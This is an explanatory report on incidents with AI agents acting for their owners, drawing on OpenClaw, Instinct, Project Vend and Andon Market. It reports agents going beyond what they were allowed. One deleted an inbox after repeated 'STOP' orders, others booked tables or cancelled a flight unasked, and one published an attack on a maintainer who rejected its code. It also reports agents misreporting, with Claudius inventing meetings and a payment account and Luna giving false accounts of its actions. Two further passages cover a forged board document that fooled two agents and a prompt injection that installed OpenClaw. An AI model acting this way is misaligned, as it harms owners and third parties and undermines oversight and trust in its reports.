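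Disconnecting the mailbox, as Stanton did, should stop an agent from sending more email through it, but may not delete what the agent has already copied. Another tester, Claire Vo, received a summary of her inbox hours after she disconnected her Google account, and the bot told her it had stored her emails in plain text for later searches. The AI Downside also reports that the company later told the *Wall Street Journal* it was taking the concerns seriously.

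In other cases, the problem was how many messages the assistant sent or who received them. Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, had set up OpenClaw to send him a news digest at 5:30 each morning. After he gave it access to iMessage, it sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife and spammed random contacts, according to Bloomberg's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026). "Rogue" may overstate what happened. Boyd blamed half-baked software, and hundreds of messages to the same two people look more like a looping error than a misunderstanding of what he wanted.

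Founders Pack's *I'm Still Recovering from Clawdbot's betrayal*, an owner's account, describes an agent that sent test posts to every LinkedIn account connected to the owner's access key. The owner had wanted to automate posting, so the mistake was where the posts went. When one key gives access to several accounts, a test on one can easily reach the others.

OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Creates Unauthorized Dating Profiles, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026), an entry in its collection of AI incidents, describes OpenClaw creating dating profiles and interacting with people for users, sometimes without the users' knowledge. At least one profile used a real person's photos without permission, so if the summary is right, the harm reached someone who had never installed an agent. The OECD labels the summary as AI-generated, so it is better treated as a pointer to news coverage than as separate confirmation.

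### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's maintainers, rejected the change because an AI had written it. The agent then published a blog post attacking him personally.

The advertising for Open-Law, a plug-in that offers legal representation to AI agents, gives this version of the story. It calls the rejected change "valid", and the plug-in's makers have an obvious interest in presenting the agent as wronged. It also quotes Shambaugh, who called the episode "an autonomous influence operation against a supply chain gatekeeper". Much other software relies on libraries like matplotlib, and maintainers keep bad code out of them. If an agent can shame a maintainer into accepting its code, the damage could extend beyond the maintainer's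 reputation to the software that depends on the library.

The agent later published an apology, but Willison reported that it seemed to be "still running riot" across other open-source projects and blogging about it. Shambaugh asked the owner to get in touch, anonymously if they preferred, so they could work out together what had gone wrong.

Some readers doubted that the agent had acted alone. Willison thought the post looked like something an OpenClaw agent might produce by itself, but pointed out that an owner could easily prompt an agent to write it while staying in full control. The post would look the same either way, so a reader would need the instructions and the agent's logs to tell which had happened.

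The operator eventually came forward anonymously and described the project as a "social experiment", which would make it an open-ended delegation. But an anonymous explanation is hard to check, and the operator has good reason to distance themselves from the post, since otherwise they arranged an attack on a stranger. Even if the explanation is true, someone who runs an experiment on people should watch it closely enough to stop it.

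Commenters online then argued about whether anyone should reveal the operator's identity. Some worried about harassment, while others had little sympathy because the operator's own agent had started the naming and shaming. The operator's anonymity makes it harder for Shambaugh to seek compensation, whoever the law would hold responsible.

Stanton's agent sent the email as if she had written it, so any embarrassment would have been hers. MJ Rathbun published under its own name, so the damage fell on its target and its operator stayed hidden.

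### What an unrequested letter can do in law

A letter can change its sender's legal position even if nobody signs a contract. Suppose a woman's kitchen floods and she claims on her home insurance. The insurer emails a few questions while she is at work. She expects her agent to prepare a draft, but it sends a reply containing these four sentences:

| Sentence in the agent's reply | Possible effect |
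|---|---|
| "The pipe had been dripping since March." | Gives the insurer evidence that the damage was gradual, which many policies exclude |
| "The floor cost $6,000." | Misstates the loss, if the receipt shows $4,000 |
| "I would take $3,000 to close this." | Makes an offer that the insurer may try to accept |
| "Please treat this as my formal complaint." | Sets a date from which a time limit may run |

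An ordinary mistake could cause any of these. The agent could have taken the date from an old email about a different pipe and the price from a guess saved in its memory files.

The first sentence is an admission. US courts generally allow one side in a dispute to use the other side's statements as evidence, including statements by people that side authorised to speak and by its agents acting within their jobs. Those rules were written with human agents in mind, so a court would have to decide how they apply to software. It might treat an email from the woman's address as her statement. Li firmly maintains that AI agents are tools whose actions the law attributes to their owners, and an insurer reading the reply will probably start from the same assumption.

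An admission like this doesn't automatically lose her the case. She can explain that she never wrote the sentence and bring a plumber's report to show that the pipe was sound in April. Her explanation will be much easier to believe if she can produce the agent's log, but the log may not have enough detail. Vogel reports that when EqualAI took executives through a simulated crisis at a fictional company, the records were too sparse to reconstruct what an agent had done.

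The second sentence is riskier, because insurance policies commonly let the insurer refuse a claim if the policyholder deliberately misstates an important fact. The woman hasn't lied, since she never saw the figure. The insurer can't easily rely on the agent's state of mind either. The legal scholars Ayres and Balkin, whom Li cites, argue that AI agents lack intentions, so the people or companies behind them are responsible. Fraud should therefore be hard to prove at this stage, but easier once she reads the email, notices the mistake and lets the insurer keep relying on it.

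What the user knew would matter in the FBI case too. Knowingly giving federal investigators false information about something important can be a crime in the United States, but a user who didn't know the email existed didn't knowingly give them anything. The user might still have to answer an investigator's questions about the email, and so might the people named in it.

The third sentence could end the claim for less than it is worth. Insurers face the same danger from their own agents. In one of Li's hypothetical examples, a claims adjuster's agent misreads a shared inbox and sends a binding settlement offer to the wrong claimant. An owner may be able to dispute an offer they never authorised, but a completed settlement is very hard to undo.

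None of the owners in this section reported that an agent had filed a document with a court or government agency on its own initiative. The alleged email to the FBI comes closest, and there is no proof that it exists. *Insurance Coverage and Bad Faith* describes a court dispute involving a chatbot, but in that case the user had sought its help. A woman named Dela Torre signed a release and accepted a settlement, and the court dismissed her case "with prejudice", so she could not bring it again. A year later she wanted to reopen it, and her lawyer told her that she could not. According to a court complaint, she then asked ChatGPT whether the lawyer was "gaslighting" her, fired her lawyers and used the chatbot instead.

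Dates can matter as much as wording. US rules on unauthorised bank transfers give a simple example, which de Bree (2026), in *A New Form of Cybertheft Powered by AI*, summarises in a newspaper column. A customer who reports the theft within two business days generally loses no more than $50. One who reports it later, but within 60 days of receiving the statement that shows it, can lose up to $500. After that, the customer may lose the protection of the cap. (De Bree counts the two days from the theft. The federal rule counts them from when the customer learns that a card or code has been lost or stolen.)

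If a thief takes $900 and the customer's agent phones the bank the next day, the customer might lose $50, provided the call counts as notice. But the bank employee may refuse to discuss an account with software and end the call. If the agent then records the task as done, the customer may not find out for weeks that the bank never accepted the report, and the loss could rise to $500. An agent might also report its owner's own payment as theft because it doesn't recognise the payee.

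In many US states, acknowledging an old debt in writing can restart the period in which the creditor may sue. An agent that asks a debt collector for more time and mentions that its owner knows the money is due could revive a debt that was too old to take to court. Sending complaints usually doesn't extend the owner's own deadline to sue. An owner who sees many confident letters in the sent folder may assume that the claim is safe when the deadline is about to pass.

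An owner who finds an unrequested letter should correct it quickly, in writing, and keep a copy of what the agent did. Waiting to see whether the letter works is risky, because the law can treat someone who later accepts an unauthorised act as having approved it, which lawyers call ratification. Hormold was pleased with the result of his agent's email. If Lemonade had paid him because of it, he would have found it hard to keep the money while disowning what the email said.

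## Owners' reports of unapproved bookings, cancellations and deletions

If an agent sends an unwanted letter, its owner can send another to correct it. But when an agent deletes mail, books a table or cancels a flight, the owner has to get back what was lost, and the mail service, restaurant or airline usually decides how much they can recover.

### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, works on making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she was trying out OpenClaw to sort her email. The agent handled a small test inbox well for weeks, according to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026), before she connected her real one. In the posts that Willison quotes, she had told the agent to "check this inbox too" and suggest what it would archive or delete, and added, "don't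 action until I tell you to."

The agent started clearing the inbox anyway. Yue published screenshots of the chat, which show the agent's commands and its notes on what they were for. One note described a "nuclear option" of trashing everything older than 15 February that wasn't on the agent's keep list. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, one with a note to keep looping until everything old was gone. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and killed its processes, according to Particle.news' *Meta AI Safety Director Says OpenClaw Agent Deleted Hundreds of Emails*.

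It isn't clear how many emails the agent removed. TechBriefly reports more than 200, and Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports hundreds. The *Summer Yue* page of the AI Incident Database, a public register of AI failures, records only that the agent "attempted to delete" emails. These accounts are all based on Yue's own posts, so they don't confirm one another.

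Yue may not have lost the emails for good. The agent's notes refer to trashing messages, and Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days before erasing them. An owner who notices the same evening can restore them, although she may have to sort them from messages she deleted herself. It isn't clear whether Yue did so. Her phrase "speedrun deleting your inbox" suggests a worse loss than the notes do.

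Her screenshots are better evidence than the ones in the FBI story because they show the agent's actual commands, not just a later description of them, though they don't show what each command did to the mailbox. She also posted under her own name about something embarrassing for someone in her job. She called it a "rookie mistake", according to 404 Media's *Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her Inbox*.

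### How an instruction drops out of a long conversation

Yue blamed compaction, which shortens a conversation that has become too long for the model. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and this has to include the owner's instructions, the agent's replies and every email it fetches. *OpenClaw goes rogue*, an article on an unofficial OpenClaw website, gives the same explanation, that her real inbox pushed the conversation past the limit and triggered automatic compaction.

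In general, compaction works like this:

1. The owner's instruction enters the conversation near the beginning.
2. The agent fetches emails, and the harness adds each one to the text.
3. When the text gets close to the limit, the harness asks a model to summarise the older part.
4. The harness replaces the older part with the summary and usually keeps the latest messages word for word.
5. The model carries on from the summary. It no longer sees the original instruction unless the summary repeats it.

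Suppose the summary of Yue's conversation read, "The user wants to clear old mail from her inbox. Keep list so far: the following messages." This describes the task fairly well but leaves out the condition that made it safe, so a model reading the summary would have no reason to wait before clearing the mail.

A ban may be especially easy to lose because it may appear only once in the conversation, while the agent's searches and decisions leave long traces. The screenshots fit this explanation. The agent still had a keep list when it started trashing mail, so it had apparently kept the results of its sorting but lost the rule about what to do with them. However, a model that still had the rule and ignored it could have written the same notes. The text of the summary would show whether the rule was lost.

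Compaction would also explain why weeks of testing gave no warning. Suppose the window holds 200,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an average email takes up 1,000. A test inbox of 50 emails would fill only a quarter of the window, so the harness would never have to summarise anything. If the agent read a real inbox of 5,000 emails, it would go through five million tokens and fill the window about 25 times. Even if each summary had a 95% chance of keeping the instruction, the instruction would have only about a 28% chance of surviving all 25. Yue would have needed a bigger test inbox to see the problem, because more weeks with the same one wouldn't have triggered a summary.

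Compaction doesn't explain why the agent kept trashing mail after she told it to stop. The harness may have held her messages until the agent finished its current run, or the model may have received them and carried on. The screenshots show when she sent each message but not when the model received it. In either case, she was trying to stop the agent through the same chat she used to give it work. Killing the processes worked because no command can run without the harness. An owner away from the computer can often get a similar result from a phone by removing the program's access in their Google account settings.

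Particle.news reported that the agent later acknowledged violating her instructions and apologised. A model can agree that it broke a rule as soon as someone mentions the rule again, so this doesn't show that the agent had remembered the rule all along. The apology also doesn't show whether OpenClaw's developers changed the software, because it came from the model and not from them.

An owner could guard against this failure by keeping the rule in a file that the harness reloads each time. The rule would then survive compaction, but the model might still not follow it. OpenClaw's "ask" mode would be a stronger safeguard, because the harness enforces it. But Yue's agent searched her mail with a command-line program, and such a program can often delete mail too. An owner who chose "allow always" to avoid approving every search might also have approved the deletions.

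The safest fix is to give the agent less access. Yue had asked only for suggestions, which an agent can make with Gmail's read-only permission. The agent then couldn't have changed anything in her mailbox, even after forgetting her instruction. Vogel also argues that an assistant should receive only the access a task requires.

### Instinct and the $200 table

In August 2026 the investor Jason Yeh asked Instinct to find open dinner reservations. It booked a table, leaving him with a $200 cancellation fee he had not approved. Vogel recounts this, citing a *Forbes* report of 26 August.

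Another version appeared in mid-September in Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026). In it, an unnamed man in Los Angeles paid a $200 cancellation fee after Instinct booked a restaurant without his authorisation. The article links to an X post by the account daniel_li02. The post's number, which encodes the time of posting, dates it to about 1 September, six days after the *Forbes* report.

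There were probably two bookings. The names differ, and the second post came after Yeh's story was in print. The matching $200 sums are less surprising than they look, because many restaurants charge a round amount per guest, such as $100 each for two people or $50 each for four. Still, the man in Los Angeles could have been repeating Yeh's story, and Direct Message News could have mistaken it for his own. The names of the restaurants or the two card statements would settle the question.

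Direct Message News also calls the charge a "no-show fee" in its headline and a cancellation fee in its text. Restaurants usually charge a no-show fee when nobody turns up and a cancellation fee when someone cancels too late. The owner might have avoided either fee by learning about the booking sooner. For example, if a restaurant allows free cancellation until 24 hours before the meal, and an agent books on Monday for Friday and tells its owner that day, the owner can cancel for free. If the agent books at noon for the same evening, the free cancellation period has already ended, and the owner owes the fee unless they go to dinner.

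An agent asked to find a table might book one because good tables go quickly. A human assistant might also take the last table and tell the boss afterwards, which would be sensible if cancelling were free but not if it cost $200. Instinct may therefore have erred as much by overlooking the fee, or treating it as unimportant, as by misunderstanding what Yeh wanted.

Neither Vogel nor Direct Message News reports that Instinct refunded either man or changed how it handles bookings. Instinct told the *Wall Street Journal* that it was taking concerns seriously, but that assurance is not a fix. The reservation service Resy also temporarily suspended another user's account after Instinct made many booking attempts.

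### The cancelled flight

In the flight case, a user asked Instinct to look up a flight's cancellation terms, and it cancelled the flight. Direct Message News found the story in a post on X, and the post's ID number shows it was made on 25 August. No other evidence for the story has appeared, and the article doesn't name the airline or give the ticket price.

According to the article, Instinct cancelled the flight while trying to display the terms, before it had shown what cancelling would cost. If so, it may have interpreted the question correctly. Many airline websites show the refund only after a passenger has started to cancel, just before the final confirmation. A person checking the terms clicks "cancel trip", reads the amount and leaves. An agent that does the same is one click away from losing the booking, and a badly labelled button or a slow page could lead it to cancel by mistake.

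This makes browser agents hard to restrict. When an agent has separate tools for looking up and cancelling a flight, the harness can allow the first and require approval for the second. In a browser, the agent may use the same clicking tool for both. Requiring approval for every click would make the agent useless, so the harness has to work out from the page which clicks need approval. The restaurant bookings may have gone wrong in the same way, since a list of open tables and the button that reserves one are often on the same page.

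Getting the seat back can be expensive even if the airline credits the full fare. Suppose the owner paid $300, receives a $300 credit, and finds that the same seat now costs $520. Rebooking it takes another $220. Without a credit, it costs the full $520, and if the flight has sold out, the owner can't buy the seat back. Instinct could cover such a loss, but there is no report that it did. The airline might also restore the booking as a favour if the owner calls quickly.

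United now restricts outside AI agents from booking or changing its reservations, as Dundas reported in *United to AI Booking Bots*. The restriction can prevent accidental cancellations, but it also stops agents from making changes their owners want.

The incidents show that Instinct could spend an owner's money or cancel something valuable when asked only a question. They don't support Direct Message News's conclusion that such failures "are not edge cases" and that they are the product. Its evidence was a handful of incidents at a service that, by the company's own figure, handled more than $1 billion a year in purchases. Even if hundreds of other users had similar trouble and didn't report it, most bookings could still have gone well.

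### Boyd's messages and Luo's dating profile

Chris Boyd started experimenting with OpenClaw at the end of January 2026 while he was snowed in at home, and the agent sent more than 500 messages after he gave it access to iMessage, according to Bloomberg. The messages caused annoyance and embarrassment but no reported financial loss. Apple lets people withdraw an iMessage for only two minutes after sending it, so he had little hope of recalling several hundred by hand.

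Boyd shut the agent down and changed its code, according to *OpenClaw AI agent goes rogue, spamming users after iMessage access granted*, a repost on a cryptocurrency exchange's website, which quotes him as saying, "It wasn't buggy. It was dangerous." OpenClaw's code is open, so a software engineer can repair it, but most people couldn't. Instinct's customers can't repair its service, but unlike OpenClaw's users, they can ask a company for their money back.

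The popularity of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, led programmers to build a dating site on the same idea, Moltmatch.com. Nectar AI then made its own version, Moltmatch.xyz, where agents talk to one another to find partners for their owners. Jack Luo, a computer science student, set up an OpenClaw agent because he "wanted to explore its capabilities" and told it to join Moltbook and other platforms. He then found that it was screening potential dates for him, AFP reported in The Star's *Hot bots* (2026).

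The agent also wrote his profile, which described him as someone who would build you a custom AI tool and then "take you on a midnight ride to watch the city lights", according to The Standard's *Hot bots AI agents create surprise dating accounts for humans*. He hadn't found a match when AFP wrote about him.

The OECD entry on the episode calls the profiles "unauthorized", which is too strong for Luo's. He had told the agent to join other platforms and hadn't named any or ruled any out, so a dating site for agents arguably counts. Few people would expect that instruction to lead to a search for a partner, but the agent didn't break any rule that he has described.

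The person whose photos appeared on another profile has a much stronger complaint. AFP looked at the most popular profiles on Moltmatch.xyz and reports that one of them, "June Wu", used photos of a model. The profile was the site's third "most wanted", with nine matches. It's unclear how much the software is to blame, since a person could have chosen the photos and given them to an agent. This is the only case here where a reporter is known to have checked the result directly.

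### Which acts an owner could undo

The table sorts the cases by what the owner had said beforehand and what they could still recover. An agent may act within a broad delegation, misread an instruction or go against an explicit one.

| Case | Kind of unapproved act | Could the owner undo it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue's inbox | Against an explicit instruction | Probably, for 30 days, if the agent only moved mail to the trash | Her own posts and screenshots |
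| Yeh's table | Misread instruction | The booking, yes; the fee, only if someone agreed to return it | *Forbes*, as retold by Vogel |
| Table in Los Angeles | Unclear, because his request is unknown | As for Yeh | One post on X |
| Cancelled flight | Misread instruction or a wrong click | Only on the airline's terms | One post on X |
| Boyd's messages | Malfunction within a broad permission | No | His account to Bloomberg |
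| Luo's profile | Within a broad delegation | The profile, yes; what people had already read, no | AFP's interview and its look at the site |

Only Yue's account rests mainly on screenshots. The accounts of the flight and the Los Angeles table have even less evidence, since each depends on a single post.

The agent that most clearly disobeyed its owner may have done the least lasting damage. Yue had forbidden the deletions and ordered the agent to stop, but she could probably have restored her mail in an evening, because Gmail keeps trashed mail in case users change their minds. The user who lost a flight had only asked a question, and an airline can resell a cancelled seat.

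Yue's case is also hard to classify. If compaction removed her instruction, the model no longer had it when it acted. That makes little difference to her, because she gave a clear order and the product didn't retain it, but it does affect the fix. A better summary would help if the instruction was lost, but not if the model still had it and acted anyway. Her orders to stop were just as explicit, and the compaction has no bearing on them.

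One case fits none of these kinds, because the people affected hadn't delegated anything. Attackers targeted Cline, an AI coding assistant, with a prompt injection, which is text written to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. The attack installed OpenClaw with full system access on thousands of machines without their users' consent, according to Krebs on Security (2026). Removing the program would not recover any private data it had already sent elsewhere.

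Vogel similarly notes that, in ordinary use, a shop may refund a mistaken purchase but nobody can take back an intimate disclosure. The dating profiles come close to such a disclosure. Luo could delete his, but anyone who had read it would still know what it said about him.

A rule that lets agents do whatever the owner can reverse, and makes them ask about the rest, is easy to follow for some tasks. An agent can archive mail instead of deleting it, or list tables without reserving one. But the agent often can't tell from the action alone whether the owner will be able to reverse it. The same restaurant booking may be free to cancel on Monday and cost $200 to cancel on Friday, so the agent has to read the restaurant's terms. It also has to tell the owner in time, because Gmail permanently deletes mail after 30 days in the trash and the owner may not miss an email until six weeks have passed.

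## Field trials and case reports of businesses run by AI agents

An agent running a shop makes hundreds of decisions over months, and a bad one may show up only as a slightly lower bank balance, whereas an owner who asks an agent to book a table can see the result the same day. The best-documented trials come from Anthropic, which develops Claude, and Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests how AI systems behave when they work alone for long periods. According to the consultancy IntuitionLabs, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund founded Andon Labs in 2023 to prepare for a future in which agents run entire businesses. Most of what is known about the trials comes from the two companies, which have published a good deal about their agents' mistakes but also benefit from the publicity.

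### The tasks that need a legal person

Running a business involves setting prices, ordering and paying for stock, hiring people and signing contracts. An AI agent can do much of this work, but some of it requires a legal person, which an AI agent isn't. A legal person is a human being or an organisation, such as a company, that can own property, make contracts and go to court.

Suppose an AI agent runs a candle shop. It can set a price of $18 by itself, because the checkout software requires only a number. But if it orders 100 candles at $9 each, a person or company has to owe the supplier the $900. A bank has to identify its customer before it opens an account, a landlord wants a tenant it can sue for the rent, and the staff need an employer who pays their wages and payroll taxes. The agent can choose the premises, interview applicants and fill out the forms, but the forms have to be in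 somebody else's name. Setting up a company doesn't solve this, because people still have to form it and open its bank account.

An agent can therefore control a business that it doesn't own. The people whose names are on the lease and the account can overrule it if they notice what it is doing.

### Project Vend's first month

In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs let an agent run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the agent, which was nicknamed Claudius and used Claude Sonnet 3.7. Under its instructions, it had to make a profit from popular products and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The published version of the instructions has a placeholder instead of the starting balance.

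Claudius could search the web, keep notes, talk to customers on the office Slack, and change the prices at the checkout. It also had a tool for emailing orders and requests for physical help, but the tool couldn't send real email. Andon Labs received the messages, played the wholesaler without telling Claudius, and sent people to fill the fridge. Of the tasks in the candle shop, the agent fully controlled only pricing. A foolish order could cost the experiment money, but it couldn't reach a supplier who didn't know about the trial.

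The shop lost money, and Anthropic concluded that it wouldn't hire Claudius to run a shop. The largest loss came from metal cubes. An employee had asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others wanted one too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. It then bought a lot of them to sell at a loss. Claudius also passed up a profitable sale when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online. It replied that it would keep the request in mind.

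Customers also talked Claudius into discounts, and sometimes into giving things away, including a tungsten cube. It offered Anthropic employees 25% off, although they made up about 99% of its customers. At that discount, an item that costs $3 needs a list price of $4 to break even. When an employee pointed out the problem, Claudius agreed and announced that it would end the discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

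Claudius also took payments through the app Venmo, and for a time told customers to send their money to an account it had made up. Anthropic doesn't report whether anyone did. In an ordinary shop this could be worse than a bad discount, because customers who followed the shop's instructions would reasonably say they had paid.

At the end of March, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with Sarah, a nonexistent Andon Labs employee. It claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address, and then promised to wear a blue blazer and a red tie while delivering products. The episode ended after Claudius wrote notes about a meeting that never happened, in which Anthropic's security team supposedly explained that the whole thing was an April Fool's joke.

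Anthropic doesn't know what caused this. The agent's own notes included an invented meeting, so the owner of a real business trying to reconstruct what an agent did would need to check its notes against bank and supplier records.

### A manager for the shopkeeper

Anthropic had suggested that better tools and instructions would fix many of these failures. Its December report, *Project Vend* (2025), describes a second phase in which it tried both. Claudius ran on newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It got software for tracking customers and orders, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and an inventory that always showed what each item had cost. It could also create payment links to collect payment before ordering.

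In the second phase, Claudius still could not make payments itself. Anthropic withheld that ability so that Claudius would always check with a person before buying anything, which is close to per-action approval for the riskiest step.

Weeks in which the shop lost money largely disappeared, and it expanded to a second machine in San Francisco and to New York and London. Anthropic thinks one of the most effective changes was making Claudius follow a procedure that required it to look up the price and delivery time of a new product before quoting either. Prices rose and the promised waits got longer, but they were more realistic.

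Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions over the same months, so it is hard to tell how much any one change helped. Its staff had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, which would have raised profits even if the agent had learned nothing. Anthropic gives no figure for the cost of running the models or paying the people who stocked the shelves, so the shop may not have made a profit once either cost is counted.

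One of the additions was a second agent, Seymour Cash, which acted as chief executive. It set targets, and Claudius needed its approval for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Seymour approved Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the store credits. A full refund costs the shop more than a discount on the same item, so fewer discounts didn't necessarily mean more money. Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable despite Seymour.

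Seymour wasn't reliable with figures either. In one message to Claudius, it set a quarterly revenue target of $15,000, reported $2,649.20 in revenue so far, and gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25 instead of $12,350.80. On some nights, the two agents drifted from business into hours of messages about "eternal transcendence".

Some of the failures were legal as well as financial. An engineer asked for a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. The engineer would buy the onions elsewhere in January, and one side would pay the other the difference between the market price and the agreed price. If onions then cost $0.90 a pound, the shop would owe $100. This is a bet on the price of onions, and a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. The agents dropped the plan only after another employee told them about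 the law.

When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius offered that person a job as its security officer at $10 an hour. It had no authority to employ anyone, and the wage was well below California's minimum. In another incident, an employee persuaded Claudius that many colleagues had voted for a particular name for the chief executive. Claudius then announced that a staff member called Mihir had been elected to the job, and the people running the trial had to take back control.

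### The forged board document

Anthropic's employees had been teasing the agent for months, but in a friendly way. To test it on people outside the company, Anthropic put a machine in the newsroom of *The Wall Street Journal* and let journalists try both the first-phase and second-phase set-ups. Reporters quickly manipulated the agent, according to the trade-press article *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (Retail Customer Experience, 2026).

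The best-known trick used a forged, official-looking document generated by AI, described in a passage from the *Journal*'s article that a commenter quoted on the programmers' forum Hacker News. The document stated that the company's board had suspended Seymour's "approval authorities" and temporarily halted all for-profit vending. Claudius passed this on to Seymour. After the two agents discussed it, Seymour accepted the supposed board decision, and everything in the machine became free for at least the second time.

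Anthropic had added Seymour to stop Claudius from giving things away, but the reporters fooled both agents with the same forged document. Anthropic noted that the two shared many blind spots because they ran on the same model. Claudius had brought the forgery to Seymour, and when Seymour had doubts, it discussed them with Claudius.

The reporters were trying to make the agent fail, so their success doesn't show how it would perform with ordinary customers. But a shop open to the public can't choose its customers, and one customer with a convincing document could cause it to lose all its stock.

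### A shop on Union Street

Andon Labs has since moved from office fridges and Vending-Bench, its simulated vending business, to a real shop. In early 2026 it took a three-year lease on 2102 Union Street in San Francisco, where Andon Market opened in April. The two founders signed the lease themselves before explaining the task to an agent called Luna, according to Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reported that Luna, which uses Claude Sonnet 4.6, received $100,000, a company card, internet access and an instruction to open a store and make a profit.

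Andon Labs told Luna to "do whatever it wanted" with the space, according to Blooloop's *Andon Market*. Luna chose the stock, prices, hours and brand, and commissioned a mural. It advertised jobs and interviewed applicants by phone. It sees the shop through security cameras, and customers can speak to it through a telephone receiver. Unlike Claudius, it can spend money. Luna and the agents working under it have access to banking, email and bookkeeping, according to Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, which draws on a report by the German magazine *Der Spiegel*.

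Few owners of personal agents would attempt open-ended delegation on this scale. Andon Labs, not Luna, legally employs the staff, with guaranteed pay and full legal protections, Fortune (2026) reported. The company said that nobody's livelihood should depend on an AI's judgement alone.

In an interview with Sherwood News, Luna's voice interface said, "I own and operate Andon Market," and described a board of advisers at Andon Labs. Luna can't own a shop, and the advisers are the tenant and the employer, so a landlord or supplier who relied on that answer would seek payment from the wrong party.

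KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, a local television report, describes early problems with the staff schedule and large, unnecessary orders. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), another AI-generated entry in its incident collection, adds that Luna gave false accounts of what it had done and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan.

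The staff corrected some of Luna's decisions. Luna planned to have no price labels and to have customers ask it for each price by phone. The employees labelled the goods anyway, though Luna still set the prices. A copy of *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* was labelled $48, with the printed price of $25 visible underneath. Schäfer also reports that Luna hadn't managed to get permits for the awning and the shop sign. An employee thought a human manager would have got them long ago.

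### What the shop earned

Less than two weeks after the opening, Luna predicted a profit within three months. The founders told KTVU that this was unlikely, and they were right. The most recent figures, from mid-September, cover about four months:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Starting budget | $100,000 |
| Left in the budget | about $62,000 |
| Takings, from 800 products | about $25,000 |
| Cost of using Anthropic's models | about $26,000 |

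The models cost more than the shop took in, even before Luna paid for stock. The average sale brought in about $31, while the models cost about $32.50 per item sold. If half of the takings were left after paying for stock, a high margin for books, the shop would have needed $52,000 in sales to cover the cost of the models.

The total loss was probably bigger than the $38,000 fall in the budget. If sales revenue went back into the same budget, Luna spent about $63,000. If that included $26,000 for the model, $37,000 was left for everything else. Two full-time employees at $20 an hour would have cost about $27,000 over 17 weeks, leaving $10,000 for the stock, the mural and four months' rent in an expensive part of San Francisco. Andon Labs therefore probably paid some of the bills from outside this budget. If the model's bill was one of them, and the only one, the shop lost about $64,000, though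 it still had some unsold stock.

Andon Labs shows the shop's finances, along with the models and instructions it uses, on a screen in the store and on its website. The figures are the company's own, but visitors have confirmed that the shop exists and that it wasn't busy. *I went to the AI-run store in SF*, published on iter.ca, describes few customers and two employees with little to do. The shop sold 800 products in four months, an average of six or seven a day.

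The model's cost may matter less to a busier shop, because much of Luna's work, such as watching the cameras and arranging shifts, would take about as much computing with 60 sales a day as with six. At this rate the model costs about $78,000 a year, which would probably pay for a human manager. An agent of this kind would have to get cheaper or sell more to be worth using. Luna also bought much of its stock from Amazon, where its customers could have bought the same things.

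Luna did better at finding people to work with. Local artists and traders now sell tea, ceramics and children's books in the shop on terms they negotiate with Luna. An employee introduces them, so this too was partly human work.

### The employee who was late

In August 2026 Andon Labs announced that its AI boss, Luna, had fired a human employee, as far as it knew the first time an AI had done so. According to Andon Labs, the employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, at times leaving the store closed for hours. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, and for months it only gave warnings and arranged extra training.

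Andon Labs then asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal. According to Stan, people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, reports that Luna also informed the employee and the other staff. Both accounts can be true if Luna wrote the messages after people had approved the decision. Only Andon Labs, as the employer, could end the contract.

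Company staff had therefore noticed the problem, found that the relevant rule was missing and asked a question that pointed towards dismissal. Barmann thought they seemed to have led Luna to its decision. Pirate Wires quotes Andon Labs' admission that Luna "needed a nudge". Its reporters also visited the shop, and an employee confirmed the firing to them. The dismissal is therefore better established than most incidents that owners report, although the headline about it is misleading.

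The lost attendance policy resembles the instruction that probably dropped out of Summer Yue's conversation with her agent, leading the agent to delete mail. Losing the policy led Luna to do too little, which is harder to notice because there is no wrong action to see.

The employee had also tested Luna's limits. Luna approved a snack run on the company card and then withdrew its approval, but the employee bought the snacks anyway. Another time, Luna told the employee to "STOP" because nobody else was there to watch the store. Luna could see the door through a camera but could not keep anyone behind the counter.

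Petersson told one reporter that a human boss would probably have fired the employee much sooner, and that the trial hadn't shown AI to be more ruthless. But he told another that developers are increasingly training models to pursue goals ruthlessly, which could lead to a future people don't want to live in. To replace the employee, Luna hastily recommended a possibly underqualified candidate who had missed the first interview.

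### A café in Stockholm

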